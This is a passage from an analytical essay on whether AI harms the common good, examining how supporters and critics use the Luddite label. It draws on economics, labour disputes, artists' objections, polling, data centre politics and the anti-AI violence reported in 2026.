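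His best evidence about the common good is an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its value. The rest goes to other people, mostly as cheaper or better products. If AI follows that pattern, the public will gain far more than the AI companies. But the public as a whole can gain a lot while some of its members, like the ten households in the invented town, lose heavily.

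Induction from past technologies also depends on which cases a person includes. Doctors warned in the 1920s that leaded petrol would poison people, and they were right. No historical record could include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to write it down. The success of tractors and spreadsheets is therefore weak evidence about existential risk.

### When machines can do the new jobs too

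Even if there is always more work to do, people may not be the ones doing it. The translators' customers created jobs for cooks and waiters because restaurants needed people. If robots could cook and serve more cheaply, the £2,500 would go to the robots' owners. George says that predictions of a jobs disaster assume that human wants suddenly stop growing, but robots could cause one even if people's wants are endless.

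The economist Anton Korinek told The New York Times in February 2026 that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy" if companies succeed in building AI that matches people at most work, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*. Tractors could not do the factory and office jobs that farm workers moved into, so their history is a poor guide to the effects of a machine that could.

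Andreessen's manifesto answers that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Comparative advantage is David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some work to others. Suppose an AI system can write twenty contracts or give ten lessons in an hour, while a person can write only one contract or give one lesson. Each lesson the AI gives means two fewer contracts, while each lesson the person gives means only one fewer, so the person should teach.

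But if an hour of AI costs £1 and a lesson from it costs 10p, anyone content with an AI teacher won't pay a person more than 10p for an hour's work. Comparative advantage means the person can still do useful work, but it doesn't guarantee a wage anyone could live on. Wages would fall less if computing stayed scarce and expensive, or if pupils insisted on human teachers. The manifesto names Ricardo among its "patron saints", though he came to think workers had good reason to fear machinery.

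People also disagree about how soon AI could do most jobs. Lichtenberg describes an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that sorts people into the "alarmed", the "patient" and the "excited". The three groups disagree about how fast AI will improve, how quickly firms can adopt it and whether new jobs will appear in time. The patient group expects adoption to take decades, which would give workers much longer to adjust.

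Lichtenberg notes that Andreessen Horowitz profits if the public stays calm about jobs, but rightly adds that this does not make its argument wrong. His more important point is that the two mistakes do unequal harm. If a government trusts the optimists and they are wrong, millions of people could lose their jobs without adequate benefits and retraining, whereas preparing for job losses that never come wastes some money. That is a good argument for preparing, but a weaker one for slowing AI, which could cost a great deal more.

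It is fair to accuse people of the Luddite fallacy if they expect mass unemployment simply because AI will do work that people do now. Friedberg's remark is also reasonable as a description of total employment so far. But calling Korinek, or a graduate who can't find a first job in programming, a "Luddite" only dismisses them.

### Slowing AI as a form of killing

Andreessen's manifesto also turns the moral charge against technology on those who would slow it down. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths are "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by an AI that was stopped from existing. He thinks AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, among other causes.

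Andreessen has a point, since a government that kept out a life-saving technology would bear some responsibility for the deaths. But murderers intend to kill, and people who want AI to slow down usually hope to save lives, even if they are mistaken. The accusation is also too broad, because it would apply to anyone who could have sped up medical AI and did something else, including Andreessen's own firm, which puts some of its money into cryptocurrencies.

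In his manifesto, Andreessen counts the deaths that AI could prevent but not those it could cause. A writer for Fortune (2023) asked in reply about "the lives that AI could just as theoretically end". Andreessen does not estimate that risk, and he lists "existential risk" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology, along with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Charles Jones and Nick Bostrom, by contrast, weigh the benefit of longer lives against a chance of extinction.

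Fortune's writer also asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and 404 Media accused Andreessen of "fighting a strawman". These objections are only partly right, because the 2023 open letter called for a pause on training more capable general systems. That would have delayed those systems' medical uses, though not narrow tools like the Swedish mammogram reader. Whether a pause leads to deaths therefore depends on which AI it covers.

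Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed it on the firm's podcast, which re-released the episode on 1 January 2026. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, went further in a series of private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. Reason (2025) quotes him as saying that in this century "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He called three people the Antichrist's "legionnaires": Bostrom, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI could cause extinction.

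Thiel has since published the argument with Sam Wolfe in the religious journal *First Things*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that their Antichrist is a kindly administrator who promises safety and uses existential risk to justify sweeping powers. In their account, people who ask for treaties and pauses help him without knowing it. Lichtenberg replies that this ends the debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a regulation with someone who thinks it serves the Antichrist. He also points out that the theory condemns the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments.

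Bostrom is an odd villain for Thiel to choose, since Bostrom's 2026 calculations often support developing superintelligence quickly. But Thiel's worry about power deserves an answer, because an authority strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might be hard to restrain or remove. People don't need to decide who serves the Antichrist to weigh that danger against the danger from AI.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a much milder version of the case in a 6,500-word essay in 2026. He found it "surprising" that so many people developing AI talk of doom, and wrote that the abundance of the future "can be shared by everyone". Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, accuses executives like him of treating public anger as a messaging problem. Zuckerberg's claim that abundance "can" be shared would also be true if the winners from AI kept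 everything, just as the Kaldor-Hicks test is met when winners could compensate losers but don't.

### Artists and synthesisers

Some supporters of AI explain opposition to it by what the opponents stand to lose. An appendix to *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book about AI in the creative industries, argues that much of the hostility to AI art comes from an established class defending its status. AI makes it cheap to produce a polished film or song, so people without money or connections can compete.

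The appendix shows that British creative work is indeed hard to enter. People from working-class homes made up 16.4 per cent of creative workers born in the 1950s and 1960s, but only 7.9 per cent of those born in the 1990s. The working class shrank over those decades, which probably explains some of the fall. Among top-selling musicians, 43 per cent went to private schools, compared with 7 per cent of the public. Unpaid internships favour people whose parents can support them, and two-thirds of creative professionals in one survey said these internships were still common.

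These figures show who works in the arts, not why anyone opposes AI. The charge needs evidence that privileged artists are more hostile to AI than poorer ones, and Woodbridge and O'Hare offer none. The appendix also accepts that AI will displace low-level copywriting, stock photography and basic translation. A beginner without family money might live on that kind of work, so AI could remove one barrier for working-class artists while creating another.

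Their main historical comparison is with synthesisers. Critics thought electronic instruments would be the end of music, complaining that they were cold and took no skill, and the appendix says that the Musicians' Union tried to ban them. Instead, synthesisers let people without a band or an expensive studio make complex music, and helped to create techno and house.

An earlier chapter of the same book tells the story more carefully. In May 1982 the union's Central London branch voted for a ban after the singer Barry Manilow replaced the string section on his British tour with synthesiser players. The union as a whole never adopted the policy. Session work did shrink, and only some players retrained and prospered. The chapter calls arguments "cheap" when they use past resistance to prove that today's resistance is wrong. According to the chapter, the musicians were right about the threat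 to their jobs but chose a poor remedy.

The appendix claims that resistance always failed, but James Petrillo, who led the American Federation of Musicians, is a counterexample from the same chapter. In October 1947 the Washington Post attacked his campaign against phonographs and juke boxes under the headline "King Ludd: 1947 Model" and doubted that many of his members were in danger of starving. Talking pictures had already eliminated about 22,000 jobs in American cinema orchestras. Petrillo's members had refused to make records for 27 months from August 1942, until the record companies agreed to pay a royalty on each disc into a fund for unemployed musicians. A second strike in 1948 led to another fund, which still pays musicians to give free concerts.

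Petrillo did not stop recorded music, but his union's members got some of the compensation that croppers and hand-loom weavers never received. Many British artists want something similar now. When the government consulted the public on copyright and AI, 88 per cent of those who used its online form wanted AI companies to obtain licences in every case for the work they train on. Woodbridge and O'Hare themselves say such demands are mostly legitimate and that the argument about class is "easy to weaponise".

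The charge of guarding status is fair against an artist who says a picture is worthless unless its maker spent years learning to draw. That rule protects people who were able to spend years training, much as keeping women off the stocking frames protected the men who worked them. But the charge does not rebut an illustrator's claim to payment for the use of her pictures, because that claim is equally good whether she grew up rich or poor. Woodbridge also runs a studio that uses AI tools, so a critic could explain away his views in the same way.

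### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) used to give an annual Luddite Award to whoever had done most to "smash the engines of innovation". In December 2015 it put forward ten nominees, including states that banned red-light cameras, campaigners against "killer robots" and "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse (ITIF, 2015). After a month of public voting, ITIF (2016) announced that the "alarmists" had won with 27 per cent of the vote, and named Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking among them.

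ITIF described Ned Ludd as a real Englishman who had led a movement to destroy mechanised looms, and said that his modern followers wanted a world largely free of risk and innovation. Few of the nominees fit that description. A state can object to cameras that fine drivers automatically and still welcome other inventions. A blog of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, replied under the headline *Spike those “Luddite” Awards: Not all innovation is good*. It also recalled that the main winners for 2014 were states that had stopped Tesla from selling its electric cars directly to customers. A year later, ITIF treated Musk, who runs Tesla, as a Luddite.

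Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, said that "of course" neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk did. He objected that frightening talk encouraged hostility to technology and could discourage investors and governments. Investors were not discouraged, though public fear can still do harm, as the extra deaths after Germany closed nuclear plants suggest. But whether a warning causes harmful panic depends partly on whether it is true, and calling the speaker a Luddite doesn't help anyone determine that.

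If "Luddite" means someone who dislikes or doesn't understand technology, it is a poor fit for AI researchers who fear their own field. The journalist Sam Blum pointed out that about 1,000 AI researchers had signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, along with Musk and Hawking. The signers wanted to stop only one use of AI.

The original meaning of "Luddite" fits AI researchers who call for a slowdown better than the modern one. Framework knitters worked machines for a living and objected to particular machines and uses, much like a researcher who builds language models but opposes autonomous weapons. The knitters, however, were protecting their trade, while researchers who ask for their field to slow down put their own jobs and shares at risk. Someone who resigns over the dangers of AI is hard to accuse of protecting their position. And if wanting AI to slow down is enough to make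 someone a Luddite, the term also covers the heads of the largest AI laboratories, who backed a slowdown in September 2026.

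## How critics of AI use the Luddites

Some critics of AI accept the name "Luddite", which AI's supporters use as an insult. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025), an essay from a Washington think tank, and Salon's *It's time to reclaim the Luddite* (2026) do so in their titles. These critics usually argue that the Luddites objected to what owners did with machines, not to machines in general. This account is more accurate than the insult, since the Luddites at Bulwell left standard frames intact. But anyone who takes the Luddites as a model also has to deal with their violence and their narrow idea of who deserved a living.

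### The neo-Luddites of the 1990s

In March 1990 Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, published *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto*. According to Crow's Nest Distribution's *The Neo-Luddites*, she wanted to give legitimacy to people troubled by modern technology. Writers and activists who claim the Luddites as a model have been called neo-Luddites ever since.

Glendinning insisted that neo-Luddites were "not anti-technology". She wanted people to ask what a new technology would destroy and who would lose by it, as well as what it would bring. She complained that someone who couldn't live without a word processor was forgetting the workers harmed by toxic chemicals in electronics factories. She favoured solar and wind power, and machines simple enough for their users to understand.

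But Glendinning's manifesto also called for dismantling nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, electromagnetic and computer technologies, along with television. The Luddites were far more selective, objecting to particular frames and particular rates of pay. Glendinning condemned whole branches of engineering, including their best uses. She was right to ask who loses from a technology, but she did not ask who would lose from dismantling it. By 1990, for example, many diabetics were injecting insulin made by genetically modified bacteria.

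Other neo-Luddites were more relaxed about technology. Roszak confessed in *In Defense of the Living Earth* that he loved films, found electricity marvellous and admired the word processor he was typing on, though he feared that dependence on computers would end in disaster. He thought a neo-Luddite could make such compromises.

Kirkpatrick Sale, who wrote a history of the Luddites, smashed a computer with a sledgehammer on stage in January 1995. He did it at a forum held by Utne Reader, which later published *The Luddites are Back*. "It felt wonderful," he told Wired, in an interview that Elon University includes in a collection of predictions from the 1990s.

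### A bet on the year 2020

The interviewer was Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, who expected technology to make life better. Sale expected civilisation to collapse within 25 years. According to Elon University's record of the bet, Kelly wagered $1,000 that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to a convergence of three disasters. William Patrick, who edited both men's books, held the cheques. Kelly published Patrick's ruling, made on the last day of 2020, in *Concluding our 25-year Bet* (2021).

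| Disaster | What Sale predicted | Patrick's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Economic collapse | The dollar, yen and mark worthless, and a slump far worse than the 1930s | Kelly won easily |
| War between rich and poor | The poorest fifth in rebellion, and poor countries rising against rich ones | A toss-up, with an edge to Sale |
| Environmental disaster | Australia unlivable because of the ozone hole, and most of Africa because of new diseases | Sale won |

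Patrick called the result "a squeaker" but decided for Kelly, because Sale needed all three disasters to win. Sale refused to accept that he had lost. Kelly replied that Sale could "only be classified as a cad", according to a Wired report quoted in the Rad Geek People's Daily blog post *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad* (2021). Kelly also offered to bet double or nothing on the next 25 years, but Sale did not take up the offer.

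Patrick was kind to Sale in giving him the environmental round because of fires, floods and melting ice. Kelly was right that Australia had not become unlivable, and Sale clearly lost on the details he had volunteered in 1995.

Even so, the bet settles little about whether computers harmed the common good. It compared 2020 with a predicted catastrophe rather than with a 2020 in which people had used computers less. Patrick thought that old industrial technology had caused most of the environmental damage and that information technology might be the only hope of repairing it. Machines can also do serious harm without bringing down civilisation, as they did when Britain's hand-loom weavers lost their livelihoods. Because Sale predicted collapse, his opponent could win without defending any particular machine.

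### From harm to control

Today's critics mostly make a narrower case. The best known is Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who published a history of the Luddites, *Blood in the Machine*, in 2023. *Justice, death or revenge* (Floreani, 2023) summarises it as the story of workers who rebelled against bosses seeking to use technology to exploit them. In a podcast interview, *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), Merchant discussed what this history means for AI and argued that, throughout two centuries of automation, a machine's power has mattered less than what managers could do with it.

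He described how this works in translation. An employer gives a translator an AI draft to check, then pays her less, arguing that checking takes less skill than translating. Many illustrators pay the rent by making pictures for companies' internal presentations, and they lose work because an AI picture that is 60 or 70 per cent as good will do. Managers can also mention AI whenever somebody asks for a raise, which may work even if the AI could not do that person's job. Mill owners may have used the first few power looms against the hand-loom weavers in much the same way.

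Merchant has heard from hundreds of workers through "AI Killed My Job", a series in his newsletter. He admits that they are "a little bit self selecting", since a translator who enjoys working with AI is unlikely to write in. The stories are good evidence of how employers can use AI to lower pay, but not of how often they do. He also doubts that AI has caused mass unemployment. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, Merchant (2026) wrote that AI was mostly making workers miserable rather than replacing tens of millions of them.

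In The New Yorker in 2023, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared AI to McKinsey, a management consultancy whose advice lets executives avoid responsibility for unpopular decisions. He wrote that the Luddites wanted economic justice and left machines alone if the owner paid his workers well. He suggested that when someone is accused of being a Luddite, we should ask whether that person opposes technology or supports economic justice.

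A Brookings essay urges the public to ask who decides what AI is used for, who benefits and who loses. It advises journalists to write "error" instead of "hallucination" when a chatbot gets something wrong, because errors can be counted and regulated. It also asks governments to regulate how AI is used, not only how companies develop it, with rules on how employers may monitor their staff and where AI may replace a human decision-maker.

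### Whether this was the Luddites' question

The stockingers would have recognised this concern with control, since they cared a great deal about who set the terms. They broke the frames of owners who cut rates and might spare identical frames whose owners hadn't. The concern fits the croppers less well, because a shearing frame left little need for their skill, whoever owned it. A kinder master could have helped only by paying men he no longer needed. And the man who wrote to Mr Smith asked about machinery's effects, specifically whether it hurt the community.

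We cannot tell whether a technology does harm just from knowing who controls it. Suppose two hospitals buy the same AI system for reading mammograms. One consults its radiologists first, and the other imposes the system and dismisses half of its radiologists. Radiologists have good reason to prefer the first hospital, but both hospitals may find equally many extra cancers. Popular control can also lead to harm, as it probably did when Germany closed nuclear plants and burned more coal.

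Some of these critics accept that AI can do good. Merchant grants that it is useful for writing code, though people still have to check the results, and he expects it to find other uses. The Brookings essay concedes less, calling the promised gains in productivity "as yet unfounded" and not mentioning medicine. It also warns that pupils who rely on AI may lose their curiosity. If they do, this would happen even in a school whose teachers owned the software, so Brookings also has to return to the question of harm.

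Asking who controls a technology has a practical advantage over asking what it does to wages, because the answer is available sooner. It took decades to find out how the power loom affected wages, but weavers could see at once who set their pay. Workers can negotiate over AI now without waiting for economists to agree on its effects.

### Bargaining over AI

In 2023, after a strike of 148 days, Hollywood's film and television writers won a contract that limited studios' use of AI. A studio cannot require a writer to use AI, and it must disclose when material it gives a writer came from AI. Text generated by AI does not count as a writer's source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce the writer's credit or pay. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on old scripts, and the union reserved the right to object.

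Actors also went on strike that year and won the right to consent and be paid when a studio makes a digital replica of them. Video game performers got similar protection in 2025, after striking for nearly a year.

These agreements come closer than anything else in the AI debate to what the stockingers wanted from the hosiers. They regulate how a machine is used, not the machine itself. They also leave out many people who have less bargaining power. Studios could not easily make films without writers and actors, but a strike by freelance illustrators would put little pressure on an advertising agency that can do without them. The gains also depend on studios continuing to need writers. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much, a studio might hire no writers, and rules about how to treat the writers it hired would not help.

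Viewers aren't represented in these negotiations either. A contract might protect writers and make films more expensive or better, and neither side has to consider which it will do.

### Refusing AI, or learning about it

Some artists refuse to use AI. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States, whose work ranged from fan fiction to ceramics. Eight never used generative AI, six rarely did and one sometimes did. Nine disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it.

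The artists valued art as something people make with and for one another. They objected mainly that generative AI exploited workers and cut those ties, not that its pictures were bad. Taylor and colleagues give an example from 2023, when someone used AI to finish one of the artist Keith Haring's last paintings and posted the result online. Haring had deliberately left the painting incomplete to represent the lives that AIDS cut short, so even a perfect completion would ruin it.

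Refusal can go further than not using a product. Taylor and colleagues describe writers who have taken their stories off the internet so that companies can't train on them, or who have posted misleading material to spoil the training data. Moderators of online art groups have restricted AI images. Such tactics work better when many people join in. The study drew on fifteen volunteers recruited through social media, so we can't infer from it how most queer artists feel. Refusal is also much harder for employees whose bosses insist on AI.

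In Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer*, Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu sympathise with people who call themselves AI Luddites but argue against refusing AI as a general policy. They compare complete refusal to abstinence-only sex education, which has not reduced teenage pregnancy and leaves young people badly informed. They think people who avoid AI will similarly be easier to manipulate. They also worry that poorer pupils will go without tools that privileged ones already use for college essays and language lessons.

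The comparison is fair for a teenager with a chatbot on her phone but weaker for institutions. A police force can learn everything about a face recognition system and then decide not to buy it. Moore and Ogbunu would probably agree, since they want communities to decide "when, where, how, and if" to use AI, with help from public experts independent of the industry.

They also say that people should demand ownership and control, as the Luddites did. But most of their proposals are about knowledge, which the Luddites already had. The croppers understood the shearing frame very well. More engineering knowledge would not have saved them, because they lacked the votes and the money to do anything about the frame.

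### Choosing as a community

The Old Order Amish, a Protestant group in North America, are the usual example of people who choose their technologies together. Each local congregation decides what its members may use. Many forbid a telephone in the house but allow neighbours to share one in a shed outside. They reason that a phone at home would interrupt family life and replace visits, while a shared one still lets people call a doctor. Sale made a similar point when he told Kelly that earlier societies had judged their technologies by values different from ours (Elon University has the passage).

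Under this method, people judge each use separately, as the Luddites often did, and can change their minds. The method also gives the congregation considerable power over anyone who disagrees. A member who wants a phone in the kitchen must give way or risk being shunned. That is easier to defend in a small church whose adult members have chosen to join than in a city of millions. A city can still make some such choices. Merchant's newsletter reported in September 2026 that New York had banned AI in its schools.

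Towns also have a choice about data centres, large buildings full of computers that need a great deal of electricity and, in many cases, water. Fortune (2026) reported that developers were proposing them in the American heartland faster than local communities had expected. According to The Week's *AI*, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed local politicians who had approved one, and opponents had stopped or delayed $64 billion worth of American data centres over two years. That figure includes delayed projects as well as cancelled ones, so it overstates what opponents have prevented for good.

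State governments have begun to respond. In the spring The Week expected Maine to become the first state to ban data centres, but New York was first with a statewide moratorium. Abrams (2026), in *Violent Anti-Tech Extremism Has Roots in History*, compares this with Texas, where the governor, Greg Abbott, has started a process that will require an audit before any data centre project goes ahead. She finds the similarity striking because the two states rarely agree about politics. An audit could come closer than a moratorium to testing whether a data centre harms the community, provided that it also counts the benefits and officials are willing to act on the findings.

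These disputes have an advantage over most arguments about AI, because residents can point to a building and a water bill. But most of the people who use the AI live elsewhere. If Festus turns down a data centre, the company may build it in a poorer town that needs the tax revenue. A town can protect its own residents this way, but it can't decide for everyone whether AI is worth the electricity.

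Cities are also arguing about Flock cameras, which use AI to record the number plates of passing cars. Some police officers have used them to stalk former partners. Several communities are cancelling their contracts or switching the cameras off, and some people have smashed them.

### What people tell pollsters

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and only 10 per cent were more excited. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) reports that opinion has grown more negative since then.

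Pew asked about feelings, so its results can't show that half of Americans think AI harms the common good, let alone that they want to stop it. Someone might worry about AI and still use it every day. In a Gallup poll in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. But few people would oppose safety in a poll, and Gallup did not name anything they would have to give up, such as an earlier cure for a disease.

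Abrams cites Gallup polling that found opposition to data centres across party lines, mainly over their effect on resources. Alex Hanna, a sociologist who studies AI, gave Fortune a broader explanation, saying that AI companies promise a future of plenty while many people are worried about their household budgets.

Merchant goes further and writes that most people want to stop the "predatory, profiteering, and extractive" form of AI. That is probably true, but hardly anyone would say they supported AI described in those words.

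### Campaigners against extinction

People who campaign against existential risk do not fit easily among the new Luddites, because many of them are enthusiastic about most technology. The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause also described a flourishing future with AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded a research institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence, but later concluded that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Katja Grace rejected the Luddite label with her remark about radioactive toothpaste. In her view, a person can refuse one deadly product without having any general attitude to technology.

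Merchant, who is happy to be called a Luddite, thinks these campaigners are worrying about the wrong thing. When readers asked him how frightened they should be after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he replied in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (Merchant, 2026) that AI would not go rogue and exterminate humanity. He wanted them to worry instead about the companies, which build systems for surveillance and replacing workers. Like Luccioni and LaCroix, he regards talk of extinction as advertising, or "doom marketing", though two more AI researchers gave up their jobs that month over the same fears.

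His main argument is that AI systems have done harm only because people programmed and directed them. That is a good reason to hold companies responsible for that harm, but it does not show that a company could always stop a more capable system.

The two groups can still work together because both want the technology companies to have less freedom, and Merchant suggests that fear of extinction may help the movement against those companies. But different things would satisfy them. If the workers at an AI laboratory took it over and shared the profits fairly, much of Merchant's complaint would disappear, but Yudkowsky would be as frightened as before. A campaigner who fears only superintelligence might not object to software that puts translators out of work.

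### A flattering picture of the weavers

Merchant describes the Luddites as people who worked at home with their families, set their own hours and "had nice lives". He calls them hackers because they modified their own machines. This description fits some weavers in the good years around 1800. But many stockingers rented their frames and went hungry when trade was bad, and Sale, who admired cottage industry, noted that weavers often worked in damp, crowded rooms. Home workshops could also be hard on the children who had to help.

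The flattering picture of cottage work makes the machines look worse, because all the hardship of factory work then seems to be the mill's fault. However, the critics' argument does not depend on that picture. A weaver whose pay fell by more than half was worse off even if his old life had been hard, and a translator can resent a cut in her rates without having loved every document.

Others point out that the Luddites failed. An April 2026 Spectator article on attacks against AI accepts Merchant's view that they were cleverer than their reputation, and adds that "they also lost". Merchant would reply, correctly, that troops and executions defeated them, but that doesn't make them a good example of how to win.

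### Buyers and patients

Critics who think mainly about workers can forget the people who use what the workers make. Merchant complains, correctly, that stockings made on wide frames were inferior and fell apart at the seam, but they may have been better than bare legs for someone who couldn't afford a better pair. He is also suspicious of AI because he thinks it teaches people to accept lower standards. But a small charity that could never pay a translator might be glad of a translation that is 96 per cent accurate, provided that the errors don't affect anyone's medical care.

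Patients have more at stake than stocking buyers did. Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, wrote in April that most people know AI can help write emails, but far fewer know that researchers use it to look for new drugs and diagnose rare diseases. She conceded that no drug created with AI had yet reached the market, although dozens were being developed. So for now, much of what patients might lose by refusing AI is still a hope, though the Swedish screening trial did find extra cancers.

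A critic can reasonably answer that the question of who gains from AI should include patients, and that Merchant's argument doesn't require a hospital to give up a useful scanner. But workers have unions and towns have councils, while nobody bargains for the people an undiscovered drug would save, so critics who ask who benefits need to look for those people.

### Violence in 2026

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a 20-year-old suspect at the company's headquarters. He was reportedly carrying a manifesto about the existential dangers of AI. Rinehart (2026) recounts in *A violent reaction to AI is bubbling* that four days earlier someone had fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and had left a note reading "No data centers".

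Some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring the attack on Altman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Rothman, in *The Rising Tide of Anti-AI Violence*, warned of "revivified, violent Luddism". The neo-Luddites of the 1990s were also associated with violence. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in a campaign against technology from 1978 to 1996. His face was in all the newspapers when Glenn (1996), in *Beardless in Barnesville*, reported on the self-named Second Luddite Congress, a gathering in Ohio.

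Luddites shot William Horsfall dead and threatened to burn people's property, so the association with violence isn't simply a slander, and critics who take their name can expect others to bring it up. Rinehart, who opposes the new violence, disputes the parallel with the Luddites' era. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Will Be Met With Violence* also condemns the violence, but compares Horsfall's murder with the attack on Altman.

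Pause AI and Stop AI, the main organisations campaigning against AI, also condemned the firebombing within days and said that the suspect had never been a member (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Someone could still have taken their warnings as a reason to attack, but that is true of any warning about a grave danger. If the danger from AI is real, keeping quiet about it could lead to far more deaths.

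GNET, a research network that studies extremism online, cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This is worrying, but an association does not show that fear makes people violent. People who already favour violence may be more fearful in general, and few people who tell researchers they support political violence will ever commit it.

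Lubrano's *War Against Technology* (2026) lists attacks by more organised groups. In January, anarchists calling themselves the Vulkangruppe attacked power cables in Berlin, partly to protest against AI's energy use, and left 45,000 homes without electricity. Lubrano believes such violence is increasing, though he admits that nobody has a full database of attacks, so the trend is uncertain. Abrams adds that established extremists, including white supremacists, have used public anger about cameras and data centres to attract recruits.

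In a second article, *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) stresses that most opposition to AI and data centres is peaceful. He thinks governments would make matters worse by treating critics as a security threat, because people with genuine complaints would have fewer peaceful ways to pursue them. The history supports him up to a point because, as an article from the Lowy Institute notes, the Luddites broke machines only after peaceful methods had failed. But a government that gave in to firebombs would encourage more of them, so it has to listen to residents who object to a data centre for reasons that would be just as good without any violence.

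The attack in Berlin was also far less selective than the raid at Bulwell. The Vulkangruppe cut off power to tens of thousands of households, most of which had nothing to do with AI, and so did more obvious harm to the commonality than the data centres it was protesting.
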